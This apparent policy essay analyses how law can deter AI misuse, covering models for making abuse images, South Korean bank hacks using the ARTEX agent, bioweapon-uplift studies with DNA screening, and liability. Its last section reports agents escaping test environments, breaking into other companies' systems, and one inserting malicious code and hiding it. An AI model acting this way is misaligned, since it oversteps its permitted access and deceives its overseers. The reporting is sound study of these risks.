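The owner of a computer may have made or downloaded an image found on its disk, and in some places these are different crimes. A watermark can help tell them apart, because some developers build in a faint signal that identifies the model that made an image. If the computer holds both a marked image and the model that the mark identifies, the owner probably made the image. But many models add no watermark, and studies disagree about whether watermarks survive retraining of the model.

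Intent is harder to prove, as with tools for making fake nudes of adults. General-purpose models can often produce explicit images too, so prosecutors can infer little about why someone had a model from what it can produce. They would need other evidence, such as file names, saved prompts or the advertisement that led the owner to the model.

Training data might supply that evidence, because someone who adapted the model using known abuse images would find it difficult to claim an innocent purpose. Statistical tests can estimate whether a particular picture was in the training data, but they still produce more false positives than a criminal court should accept. The tests work better on small add-on files trained on few pictures, and many of these models are such files. An investigator also has to know which picture or person to look for.

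A suspect might also hold several files that together produce abuse images, though none would count as a generator on its own. The British wording partly covers this case because it includes things that facilitate the creation of such images. However, someone must still have made or adapted each item for that purpose, which excludes a general image editor.

Investigators can't run the model to see what it produces, because that would create new abuse images and, where the model depicts a real child, harm that child again. Researchers are working on tests that instead examine a model's internal activity, which can suggest that an add-on file specialises in abuse material. Nobody has shown that such a test is reliable across other kinds of model, or that a court would accept it. American researchers also have no legal exemption for checking these methods on real material, though Britain plans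 to introduce one.

For now, the British offence is likely to work best against people whose devices also contain much other evidence. It is still useful because prosecutors can charge a suspect who has deleted his images but kept a model with an incriminating name. In the deterrence formula, it raises the chance of punishment after the police have found someone but doesn't affect whether they find him.

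### Searching devices

A government could raise the chance of detection by searching devices before anyone has shared anything. Britain is doing this only at the border. Under the 2026 Act, an officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller is carrying abuse material may require him to unlock his phone or laptop for a scan. The scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the device's files with a police database of millions of known images. It doesn't copy anything or display other files. A traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

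According to the factsheet, 70% of the 44 devices examined in trials with volunteers, about 31, yielded useful intelligence. A third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The sample is small, and officers presumably had some reason to approach the people in it, so the results can't be generalised to ordinary travellers.

The scan recognises only images that the police already have. The factsheet acknowledges that it will miss newly created material, which includes any AI-generated image that somebody has just made on his own computer. The scan will still catch people who also carry older images, as many offenders may.

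To find new images, software would have to classify each picture by its content, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a country scans 50 million devices, of which 100,000 contain abuse material, and the software recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would correctly report 90,000 people and wrongly report 49,900. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would report 499,000 innocent people, and about 85% of all its reports would be false. Many of those people would be parents with photos of their children in the bath, and officers would have to look at the photos to establish that the reports were false.

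Those who favour scanning answer that the harm is too serious to leave alone. Synthetic images often show real children, offenders use them for blackmail and grooming, and large numbers of fakes can delay the search for a child who is being abused now. Supporters also point to less intrusive designs. The recent IWF item *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* includes a call for "nudity blockers" on teenagers' phones, and Family Law's *Government plans device-level restrictions on nude images for children* reports that ministers are planning something similar. Software of this kind, if it only hides a picture from a child, is much less intrusive than software that reports an adult to the police.

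Opponents object to the search itself, even if it is accurate. The Supreme Court put this most sharply in *Stanley*, writing that a state has no business telling a man alone at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch". Opponents also worry, more practically, that governments could later make the same software look for political leaflets or leaked documents. Security researchers and privacy groups raised this objection in 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known abuse images as users uploaded them to its cloud service. Apple dropped the plan the following year.

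The opponents of scanning everybody have the better case. A phone maker can control what runs on its phones, but the owner of a desktop computer can install a different operating system without the scanner. Anyone able to run an image model at home could probably do this or find instructions. Scanning would therefore search millions of innocent people while missing many of those it was meant to find. A search based on a specific suspicion is easier to defend. The British border power is closer to this, although travellers have to trust officers to apply its test honestly.

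The public may prefer to regulate the models themselves. In a poll published with the IWF's March report, 82% of British adults thought the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Developers could, for example, leave abuse images and pornography out of the training data, which would reduce the harm from private use without home searches. But foreign developers would have to agree to this, and it would not change the image models that people already have.

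## Criminal users: two hacking cases in South Korea

Hacking is a fairer test of criminal law than private use, because a hacker who steals customer records or demands money has victims with good reason to report him. The police may never learn of someone who uses a model only at home. In autumn 2026 South Korean police investigated two series of attacks in which the hackers used the same Chinese AI tool, ARTEX. They caught seven suspects in one case and have announced no arrest in the other.

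### A free tool for testing security

Companies hire specialists to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses they find. ARTEX automates this work. It connects to outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and is not a language model itself, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) reports that a Chinese security engineer published the source code, so users could choose the model and change how the tool worked. ARTEX won a Chinese competition for AI security agents in September.

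After news of the attacks broke, the developer added a ban on break-ins and data theft to the terms of use, and on October 8 stopped publishing ARTEX. Newsway's *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'* (2026) points out that copies already in circulation still work. The ring that police later caught kept hacking until October 13.

ARTEX contains no weights, so a rule on releasing weights would not have covered it, though criminal law still applies to anyone who hacks with it.

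### The attacks on financial firms

The breaches came to light on September 30. By October 14 regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims included four banks, several smaller lenders and two cryptocurrency businesses. The records contained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use to prove their identity. Regulators had found no sign that the attacks exposed account or card numbers, and had not established whether one group was behind them all.

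The American security company CrowdStrike traced some of the attacker's servers and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the models CrowdStrike named. The attacker mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

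The published accounts don't establish whether the attacker ran the Chinese models on his own machines or used a hosted service. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, calls the DeepSeek model the "backend" of ARTEX, which could describe either. Grok probably ran on a company's servers, since xAI normally sells access to its newest models without releasing their weights.

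The records available to investigators depend on how the attacker accessed the model. If he used DeepSeek's own service, the company may have account and payment records that Chinese police could demand. If he used an American host, it might have records that US authorities could share with South Korea. If he ran the weights himself, no such records exist.

An attacker who paid to use DeepSeek's model on the company's own service could have carried out the same attack even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. So until somebody establishes how the attacker ran the models, the case is weaker evidence about the effects of publishing weights than the House chairmen suggest.

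The best lead came from a server the attacker had carelessly left exposed. Coker reports that anyone on the internet could open some of its folders, which contained the histories of his Claude Code sessions. In one session he had asked for help finding Telegram groups that sell stolen Korean data. In another he had asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, a city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably his own, but Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reports that the company cannot confirm this. The details are also inconsistent, because he first entered a birth date that would make him 19, so the résumé could describe someone else or an invented person.

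These session records show that a local tool can leave evidence even when no AI company is monitoring it, but investigators could read them only because he had left the folders open. His internet addresses were less helpful. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that officials linked the addresses to at least 12 countries, and police said that most of the 28 they had identified served to hide his location.

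Police started looking into the attacks on October 1. By October 6 they had opened a formal investigation with 28 officers (임, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 정식 수사…4개팀·28명 전담팀 투입*). Three days later they added 15 specialists in digital evidence and international cooperation (서, 2026, *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*). The resulting team of 43 is larger than the unit that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. At €80,000 a year per officer, the figure assumed earlier for an AI Act inspector, the team would cost almost €290,000 a month.

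South Korea had opened a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency on October 2, and police must notify it of serious cases. They notified it of this one after concluding on October 20 that the attacks might also have broken the law on electronic financial transactions. Seoul Shinmun's *금융권 해킹 사건 통보받은 중수청* (2026) reports that the agency had filled only about 66% of its posts and had vacancies for cyber investigators. On October 23 the agency declined the case, so it stayed with the police. Segye Ilbo's *‘금융권 해킹’ 도로 경찰로* (2026) reports that the agency declined because the police had already made considerable progress and were working with agencies abroad. The police do not appear to have arrested anyone since.

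China's foreign ministry said on October 8 that it was not familiar with the matter and that China opposes hacking.

### The ring that police caught

On October 26 Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations since September 2025. 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, calls this South Korea's first arrest for large-scale hacking with generative AI, and reports that the suspects used the same tool as in the attacks on financial firms. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, lists hospitals, universities, private tutoring schools and golf courses among the victims. One funeral company had 1.22 million records stolen, and some of the schools' data was about children.

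The group also tried to extort a total of 360 million won (about $272,000), according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), which reports that 38 organisations suffered losses. That is only around $7,000 per organisation. How much anyone paid is not public.

The alleged leader, a 32-year-old man, adopted an AI coding agent and ARTEX at the end of August. He then broke into 60 organisations in 44 days, from August 31 to October 13. The group had broken into only about 30 in the previous year, so its pace rose about sixteenfold. AI may not explain the whole increase, because he was also gaining experience and may have chosen easier targets.

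The case reported in 박 (2026), *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, is better evidence that AI greatly speeds up trained hackers than that it turns beginners into hackers, although the article presents it as a sign that anyone can now hack with AI. The leader has no computing degree and told police that he had learned from videos and blogs, but according to 何, he had also spent about three years carrying out simulated attacks at a security company.

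Police sent him to prosecutors in custody on October 23. The other six suspects were still being questioned when police announced the case.

### The laws that applied

The police relied on laws that do not mention AI. The main one in both cases is South Korea's network law, under which entering a computer system without permission carries up to five years in prison. The ring's leader is also suspected of extortion, which carries up to ten years, and attempted extortion. Whoever attacked the financial firms could face up to ten years under the law on electronic financial transactions. South Korean courts can apply these laws to a hacker abroad because the damage occurred in South Korea.

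South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. It regulates businesses that develop AI or offer AI-based products and services. These businesses must tell customers when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Companies that offer AI for sensitive purposes, such as medical care or loan decisions, must manage the risks and provide human oversight. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

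The Act adds almost nothing in these two cases because it has no list of banned uses and places no duties on someone who uses a model to commit a crime. It could matter for DeepSeek or Zhipu because it covers foreign businesses whose activities affect South Korean users. But its computing threshold is the same as California's, and DeepSeek's models were below it in 2025. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $23,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

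Both cases support Perault's argument that existing criminal law covers most misuse of AI. South Korean prosecutors would gain little from a new offence of hacking with AI. The obstacle in the attacks on financial firms is that the police have no suspect they can arrest.

### Why only one case has led to arrests

The table applies the four conditions for deterrence to both cases.

| | Attacks on financial firms | Extortion ring |
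|---|---|---|
| Does somebody notice? | Yes, 16 firms by mid-October | Yes, though 何 reports that only 15 organisations had reported damage |
| Can the authorities identify the offender? | Only an unconfirmed lead | Seven suspects |
| Can they reach him? | Not if he stays in China, unless Beijing helps | Yes, the leader is in custody |
| Does the penalty matter to him? | Long sentence in law, but little chance of serving it | Possible prison sentence of many years |

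A border most affects whether police can reach an offender. South Korea and China have had an extradition treaty since 2002, but Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. If the attacker is a Chinese citizen living in Guangdong, South Korea can send its evidence to China and ask it to prosecute. China could do so under its own hacking laws, but South Korea cannot compel it to.

A hacker in China loses his protection from extradition if he travels. In August 2025, Thailand extradited a Chinese man to South Korea on accusations that he led a ring that hacked phone companies' websites and stole more than 38 billion won from wealthy South Koreans. A hacker who knows of such cases can avoid the risk by staying in China, which is a much smaller sacrifice than going to prison.

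But the border may not be the main reason for the different outcomes so far. Police have not confirmed who attacked the financial firms, so they might be no closer to an arrest even if the attacker lived in South Korea. The extortion ring was active for 13 months, while the attacks on financial firms became public only on September 30. Extortionists also have to contact their victims and arrange payment, which gives police more leads than a theft without such contact.

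The two cases are not a random sample either, because police publicize the rings they catch and the public rarely hears about the ones they never find. We also can't use the cases to measure how much harm comes from open weights. The published accounts of the ring's case name ARTEX and an AI coding agent but not the models behind them, which may have been closed American models.

### How often police solve cybercrime

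National statistics give a better idea of how often police solve cybercrimes. South Korea's National Police Agency recorded about 234,000 cybercrimes in 2020 and cleared around 158,000 (67%). Most were frauds and similar offences, whose victims can often give the police a bank account or phone number. Of 4,344 intrusions into computer networks, the police cleared only 911 (21%).

These figures leave out crimes that nobody reported. *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the think tank Third Way, estimated that US police made an arrest for about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. The South Korean rate is about seventy times higher, but the two countries count different things, so the rates can't be used to compare their police. Both rates suggest that a hacker will probably get away with any given attack.

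A hacker who attacks many victims takes the risk many times. If *r* is the chance that one intrusion leads police to him, the chance that they catch him after *n* intrusions is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Suppose one victim in six reports the crime, close to the 15 of about 90 victims who reported the ring, and police clear 21% of reported intrusions. Then *r* is 3.5%, and a hacker has a 66% chance of having been caught after 30 intrusions and a 96% chance after 90. These estimates are too high, because someone who hides his tracks well usually does so every time. For a hacker whom police cannot reach, *r* is close to zero and further attacks hardly raise his risk.

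AI lets a hacking ring do far more damage before it is caught, even if the eventual punishment is the same. If police needed 90 days from the first report to make an arrest, the ring would have hit seven or eight more organisations at its old pace of one every twelve days, and more than 120 at its pace with AI.

### Protecting the targets

A government can also make attacks less likely to succeed. South Korean regulators reviewed 555 financial firms by October 8 and found security weaknesses at 130 of them, or 23%. Park lists common problems such as missing security updates, systems that their makers no longer support, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

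These are old problems with known solutions. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had supplied all the skill this attacker needed, but that poor basic security had allowed him to succeed. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the regulators reached a similar one. The secretary general of the Financial Services Commission, the country's main financial regulator, said firms were still failing to meet basic requirements despite repeated warnings.

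Banks are easier to regulate than hackers because the regulator knows where each bank is, can inspect it and can threaten its managers. Better security also protects against attackers abroad and against models that nobody has published yet. The commission plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable, and parliament decided to question the heads of the five largest banks.

Some existing rules may make it harder to improve defences. South Korean financial firms must keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which limits their use of outside AI services to look for weaknesses. Lee reports that regulators have been discussing since June whether to relax this rule. Relaxing it could help firms find flaws sooner, but it would also connect more systems to the outside, so regulators would have to do it carefully.

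Even a conscientious company can miss something. If it has 20 systems that an attacker could try, and each has a 95% chance of being properly maintained, the chance that all of them are is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Meyers therefore advises banks to test every system they own as well as the central banking system. AI agents can help defenders do this cheaply, just as they help attackers.

Banks are also the easiest targets to protect, because they have money and a regulator that watches them closely. The ring's victims included tutoring schools and golf courses, which may have no security staff. South Korea's privacy regulator can fine organisations that protect personal data badly, and in August 2025 it fined the phone company SK Telecom about 135 billion won after a breach that affected 23 million people. But it can't inspect every tutoring school, so a government could help small organisations more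 by requiring their software suppliers to install updates automatically.

Protecting targets also shifts the cost to hospitals and schools, which have to pay for stronger defences after a developer abroad publishes a model for free. Supporters of open weights can reply that hospitals needed those defences anyway, because criminals attacked them long before AI. That is true of old flaws that hospitals should have fixed years ago, but less true if new models find flaws faster than software makers and hospitals can repair them.

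### Time to prepare

One argument for not restricting the release of weights is that defenders get a head start. The most capable models are usually closed when they first appear, so their developers can let software companies use them to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected companies access for defensive work.

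The head start is enough only if

*a* + *f* + *u* < *L*

where *a* is the time defenders wait for access, *f* is the time they need to find and repair a flaw, *u* is the time users need to install the update, and *L* is the lag between the best closed and open-weight models. Suppose access takes one month, the repair takes two and installation takes three. With a lag of six and a half months, defenders finish about two weeks early. With a lag of five months, attackers have a month in which the flaw is still open.

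In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The House chairmen consider it unsafe to rely on that lag. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

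The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's figure describes open-weight models in general, while the chairmen rely on one model's performance at one kind of task. A strong model can catch up early on one task even if the usual lag is longer. The American developer competes with Zhipu and the chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so both have reasons to stress how quickly Zhipu is catching up. But an attacker needs only one model that is good enough, so the shortest lag matters more to a hospital than the average lag.

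A difference of one or two months also matters little to an organisation that takes years to install updates. Many of the 130 South Korean firms had not fixed flaws that were already public. The head start mainly helps companies that act on it, such as large software makers and well-run banks, and does little for a golf course whose unsupported booking system was vulnerable before either model existed.

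The lag also depends on when developers choose to release weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model as a service. If developers waited six months, defenders could use the hosted version in the meantime while its developer watched for misuse. South Korea cannot impose such a delay on a Chinese company, so it has to strengthen its banks' defenses in whatever time it gets. An agreement between governments could impose one, which weakens the claim that controls on publishing weights are unnecessary. Supporters of open weights would lose less from a delay than from a ban, though researchers and small companies would have to wait for each new model's weights.

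## Biological weapons and other harm too large to punish afterwards

The attacks on South Korean firms did limited damage, for which several years in prison is a serious penalty. A biological attack could kill millions of people. Because no court can impose a penalty in proportion to that harm, the threat of punishment is weakest against the most harmful attacks.

### The most an offender can lose

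In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, while regulation has the government set safety rules that apply whether or not any harm occurs.

He identifies four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better. Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and it can be cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when the party at fault could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

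Suppose a precaution costs *x* and lowers the chance of an accident from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The accident would do harm *H*, the company has assets *A*, and the victims have a chance *s* of suing successfully. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

*x* < *s* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, making it larger gives the company no further reason to be careful.

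In this invented example, a company with assets of €20 million builds a product on a downloaded model. Testing the product properly costs €1 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.1%. If an accident happens, the victims always sue and win.

| Harm if the accident happens (*H*) | Average harm that testing prevents | Average damages that testing saves the company |
|---|---|---|
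| €10 million | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| €1 billion | €9 million | €180,000 |
| €10 billion | €90 million | €180,000 |

If the accident would cost €10 billion, the benefit to society from testing is ninety times its cost, but the company saves only €180,000 by paying for it, so it will skip the tests. A rule that requires testing before launch can change the company's decision with a much smaller penalty. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the tests and fine them €2 million each, the expected fine alone equals the cost of testing.

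Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studies injurers who cannot pay everything they owe, and Shavell (2005) adds that such people engage in dangerous activities too often. A government can respond by requiring companies to hold minimum assets or insurance. That would work for a company selling a product in Germany, but not for a person running downloaded weights.

Officials who set rules in advance, however, may not know which precautions matter. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally best. But liability for AI is uncertain. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a briefing by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds no precedent on whether a developer is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack.

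Shavell wrote about accidents and money, but there is also a limit to how much prison can punish someone. A murderer who already faces life in prison risks little more by killing a thousand people. Prison deters an attacker who expects to die even less. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of surviving, a prison sentence counts a tenth as much in his decision, even before he considers the chance of being caught. He often wants revenge or the success of a cause, and a fine can't take those away.

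Punishment can come slowly after a biological attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI took until 2008 to conclude that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent them. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats tracing an attack to its source (attribution) as a form of deterrence. Faster attribution might well deter a government or an organised group, but it would do little to deter someone who doesn't plan to survive.

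Harm that crosses borders also weakens governments' incentives to prevent it. Germany has about 1% of the world's population. If a pandemic that began there hurt everyone equally, about 99% of the harm would fall on people German politicians do not answer to. Each government therefore has too little reason to pay for precautions, much like the company in the table.

### What a law on AI use could add

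Almost every country already outlaws biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to have laws against private groups doing so. In the United States, even an attempt can lead to life in prison, so a new offence of planning a biological attack with AI would not increase that penalty.

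A law on AI use could still improve the chance of detecting a plot. It might require companies that host models, including Chinese open-weight models, to look for requests for help with weapons and report them to the police. This would catch careless plotters and those who need to rent hardware to run the largest models, but not someone who runs a smaller model at home.

Legislators could also copy the British offence of possessing a model adapted to make child abuse images. But a model with enough information about viruses to help an attacker is also useful to vaccine researchers, so the offence would have to cover only models that somebody had deliberately trained for weapons work. The offence would let the police arrest someone before an attack if they had already found him for another reason.

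### How much models help non-experts

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government testers in Britain and the United States now treat such an attack as a credible concern. How credible it is depends partly on "uplift", the help a person gets from AI beyond what they could find without it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early studies that found no significant benefit from using a language model. One was a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, some of which had a model as well as the internet, and the other was a trial by Anthropic with 30 experts. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, however, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Sonnet 4.

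The largest gains come on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biology had up to 13 hours to work on problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use several language models and others only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and on several tests they did better than experts. The models often scored higher still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

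Laboratory work has given a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical laboratory tasks with or without language models. About 5% of those with models completed the whole series, compared with 7% of those without. The models seemed to help modestly with some intermediate steps. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

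Researchers disagree about whether laboratory trials or written tests matter more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that practical skill is one of the main barriers for novices, and that tests of written plans do not measure it. On that view, a novice with an excellent plan still fails in the laboratory. Others argue that better knowledge widens the pool of people who could make a serious attempt, and that some of them will already have laboratory training. Both views can be true. The trials suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but they provide little evidence about a biology graduate who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge.

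The results are also getting old. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of that time in many areas. Its null result therefore gives little reassurance about a model available to download in December 2026.

Few studies have looked at open-weight models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an unusually demanding test from August 2025. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and let it search the web. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. It might have added slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models.

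*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI tests in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

In the most recent trial, the American company Reflection tested whether its open-weight model, Beam, gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither offers material help. The trial had few participants, one of whom had a very unusual result. It covered only one pathogen and included no laboratory work. A trial this small can't rule out a substantial effect. Reflection, which wanted to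 publish Beam, used the result as one input to its own risk assessment.

This kind of comparison is meant to measure marginal risk. It overlooks small increases that add up over several releases, and it compares only abilities, not access. A closed model may be as capable in biology as an open one, but anyone can download an open model with its safeguards removed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked such a model for help with starting a pandemic and got an answer. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer would have worked.

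Developers can try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject in some studies but had no useful effect in one attempt with gpt-oss.

No published study shows that an open-weight model enables a novice to make a biological weapon. But the harm would be so large that even a small probability matters. If a release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected death toll would be 1,000. The published trials could not detect a risk that small.

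### Screening orders for DNA

A government can also act later, when someone has to turn a plan on a computer into something physical. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some have benchtop synthesisers, which make it on site. Screening means checking who the customer is and comparing each order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It works the same way whether the customer planned with Kimi, a closed American model or a textbook, and the police don't need to know what happened on anyone's computer.

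On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that is close to Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers instead of AI models. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, those suppliers must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers' identity, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

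Laboratories have strong reasons to comply. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The False Claims Act applies here, as it does to the procurement rules on Chinese models. In terms of the deterrence formula, the university has a lot to lose and the government knows where to find it.

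The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals. A supplier with both covered and privately funded customers may screen everybody, but one that serves only privately funded customers has little reason to bear the cost. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes the underlying problem, which is that suppliers pay for screening while society as a whole benefits. As in other cases, a supplier that decides not to screen bears only a small part of the resulting harm.

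In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports further criticisms from American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but finds some key terms vague, and he worries that a determined buyer could avoid checks that each supplier carries out separately. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover new machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers can choose whether to offer to buy old machines back. She adds that a person can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work the policy assigns it.

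Congress could extend the duty to all American suppliers. Two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber, would move toward this, and large American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter signed in June by scientists and former White House officials, also endorses such legislation. Without a statute, a future president could revise or withdraw the policy.

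The EU is further behind, with no common screening duty in force and national rules that differ or do not exist. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce a common duty. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal includes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers, and an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI. In June 2026 ministers agreed on an accompanying directive (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). They were still divided over the Act itself because of a dispute, unrelated to biosecurity, about how long drug companies keep their monopolies (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026).

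A foreign supplier can ignore American law if it has no American customers. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if suppliers must screen to sell in the American market, many will adopt screening worldwide without a treaty. A government has much more leverage over these suppliers than over a developer like Moonshot, because a DNA supplier must ship a physical product to a paying customer each time, whereas a developer can give its weights away in a single release.

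Nearly all suppliers have to screen, though. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it well, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of facing an effective check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the checks entirely. The foundation therefore also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

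Gronvall regards screening as one measure among many and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Both reduce the harm from an attack rather than the attacker's chance of success, so they still work when every earlier control has failed.

### When an AI agent causes harm that nobody wanted

Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intend or knowingly risk, but an AI agent can do damage that its operator tried to prevent. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal by running commands or operating other software.

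Several incidents in 2026 involved agents of this kind. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before anyone knew which models were responsible. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. MacCarthy recounts that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then hide what it had done. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

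Most of these models were closed, and the companies involved were far better equipped than an ordinary deployer, so the incidents do not show that publishing weights makes agents more likely to misbehave. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Publication does affect how misbehaviour is corrected, because people who have downloaded the weights have to install any corrected version themselves. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training data is harmless.

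Duties on deployers can do a lot to prevent such harm. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that whoever builds an agent into a product decides how much damage it can do. His example in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) is an agent that proposes deleting an article. The publishing software determines whether the agent may delete anything, whether a person must approve, whether the deletion can be undone and whether it is logged. A law could require such precautions wherever the model comes from.

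They are far less adequate if a single failure would be disastrous. Suppose 10,000 companies run a capable agent, and each careless one has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident. If *m* of them are careless, the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is

1 − 0.99^*m*

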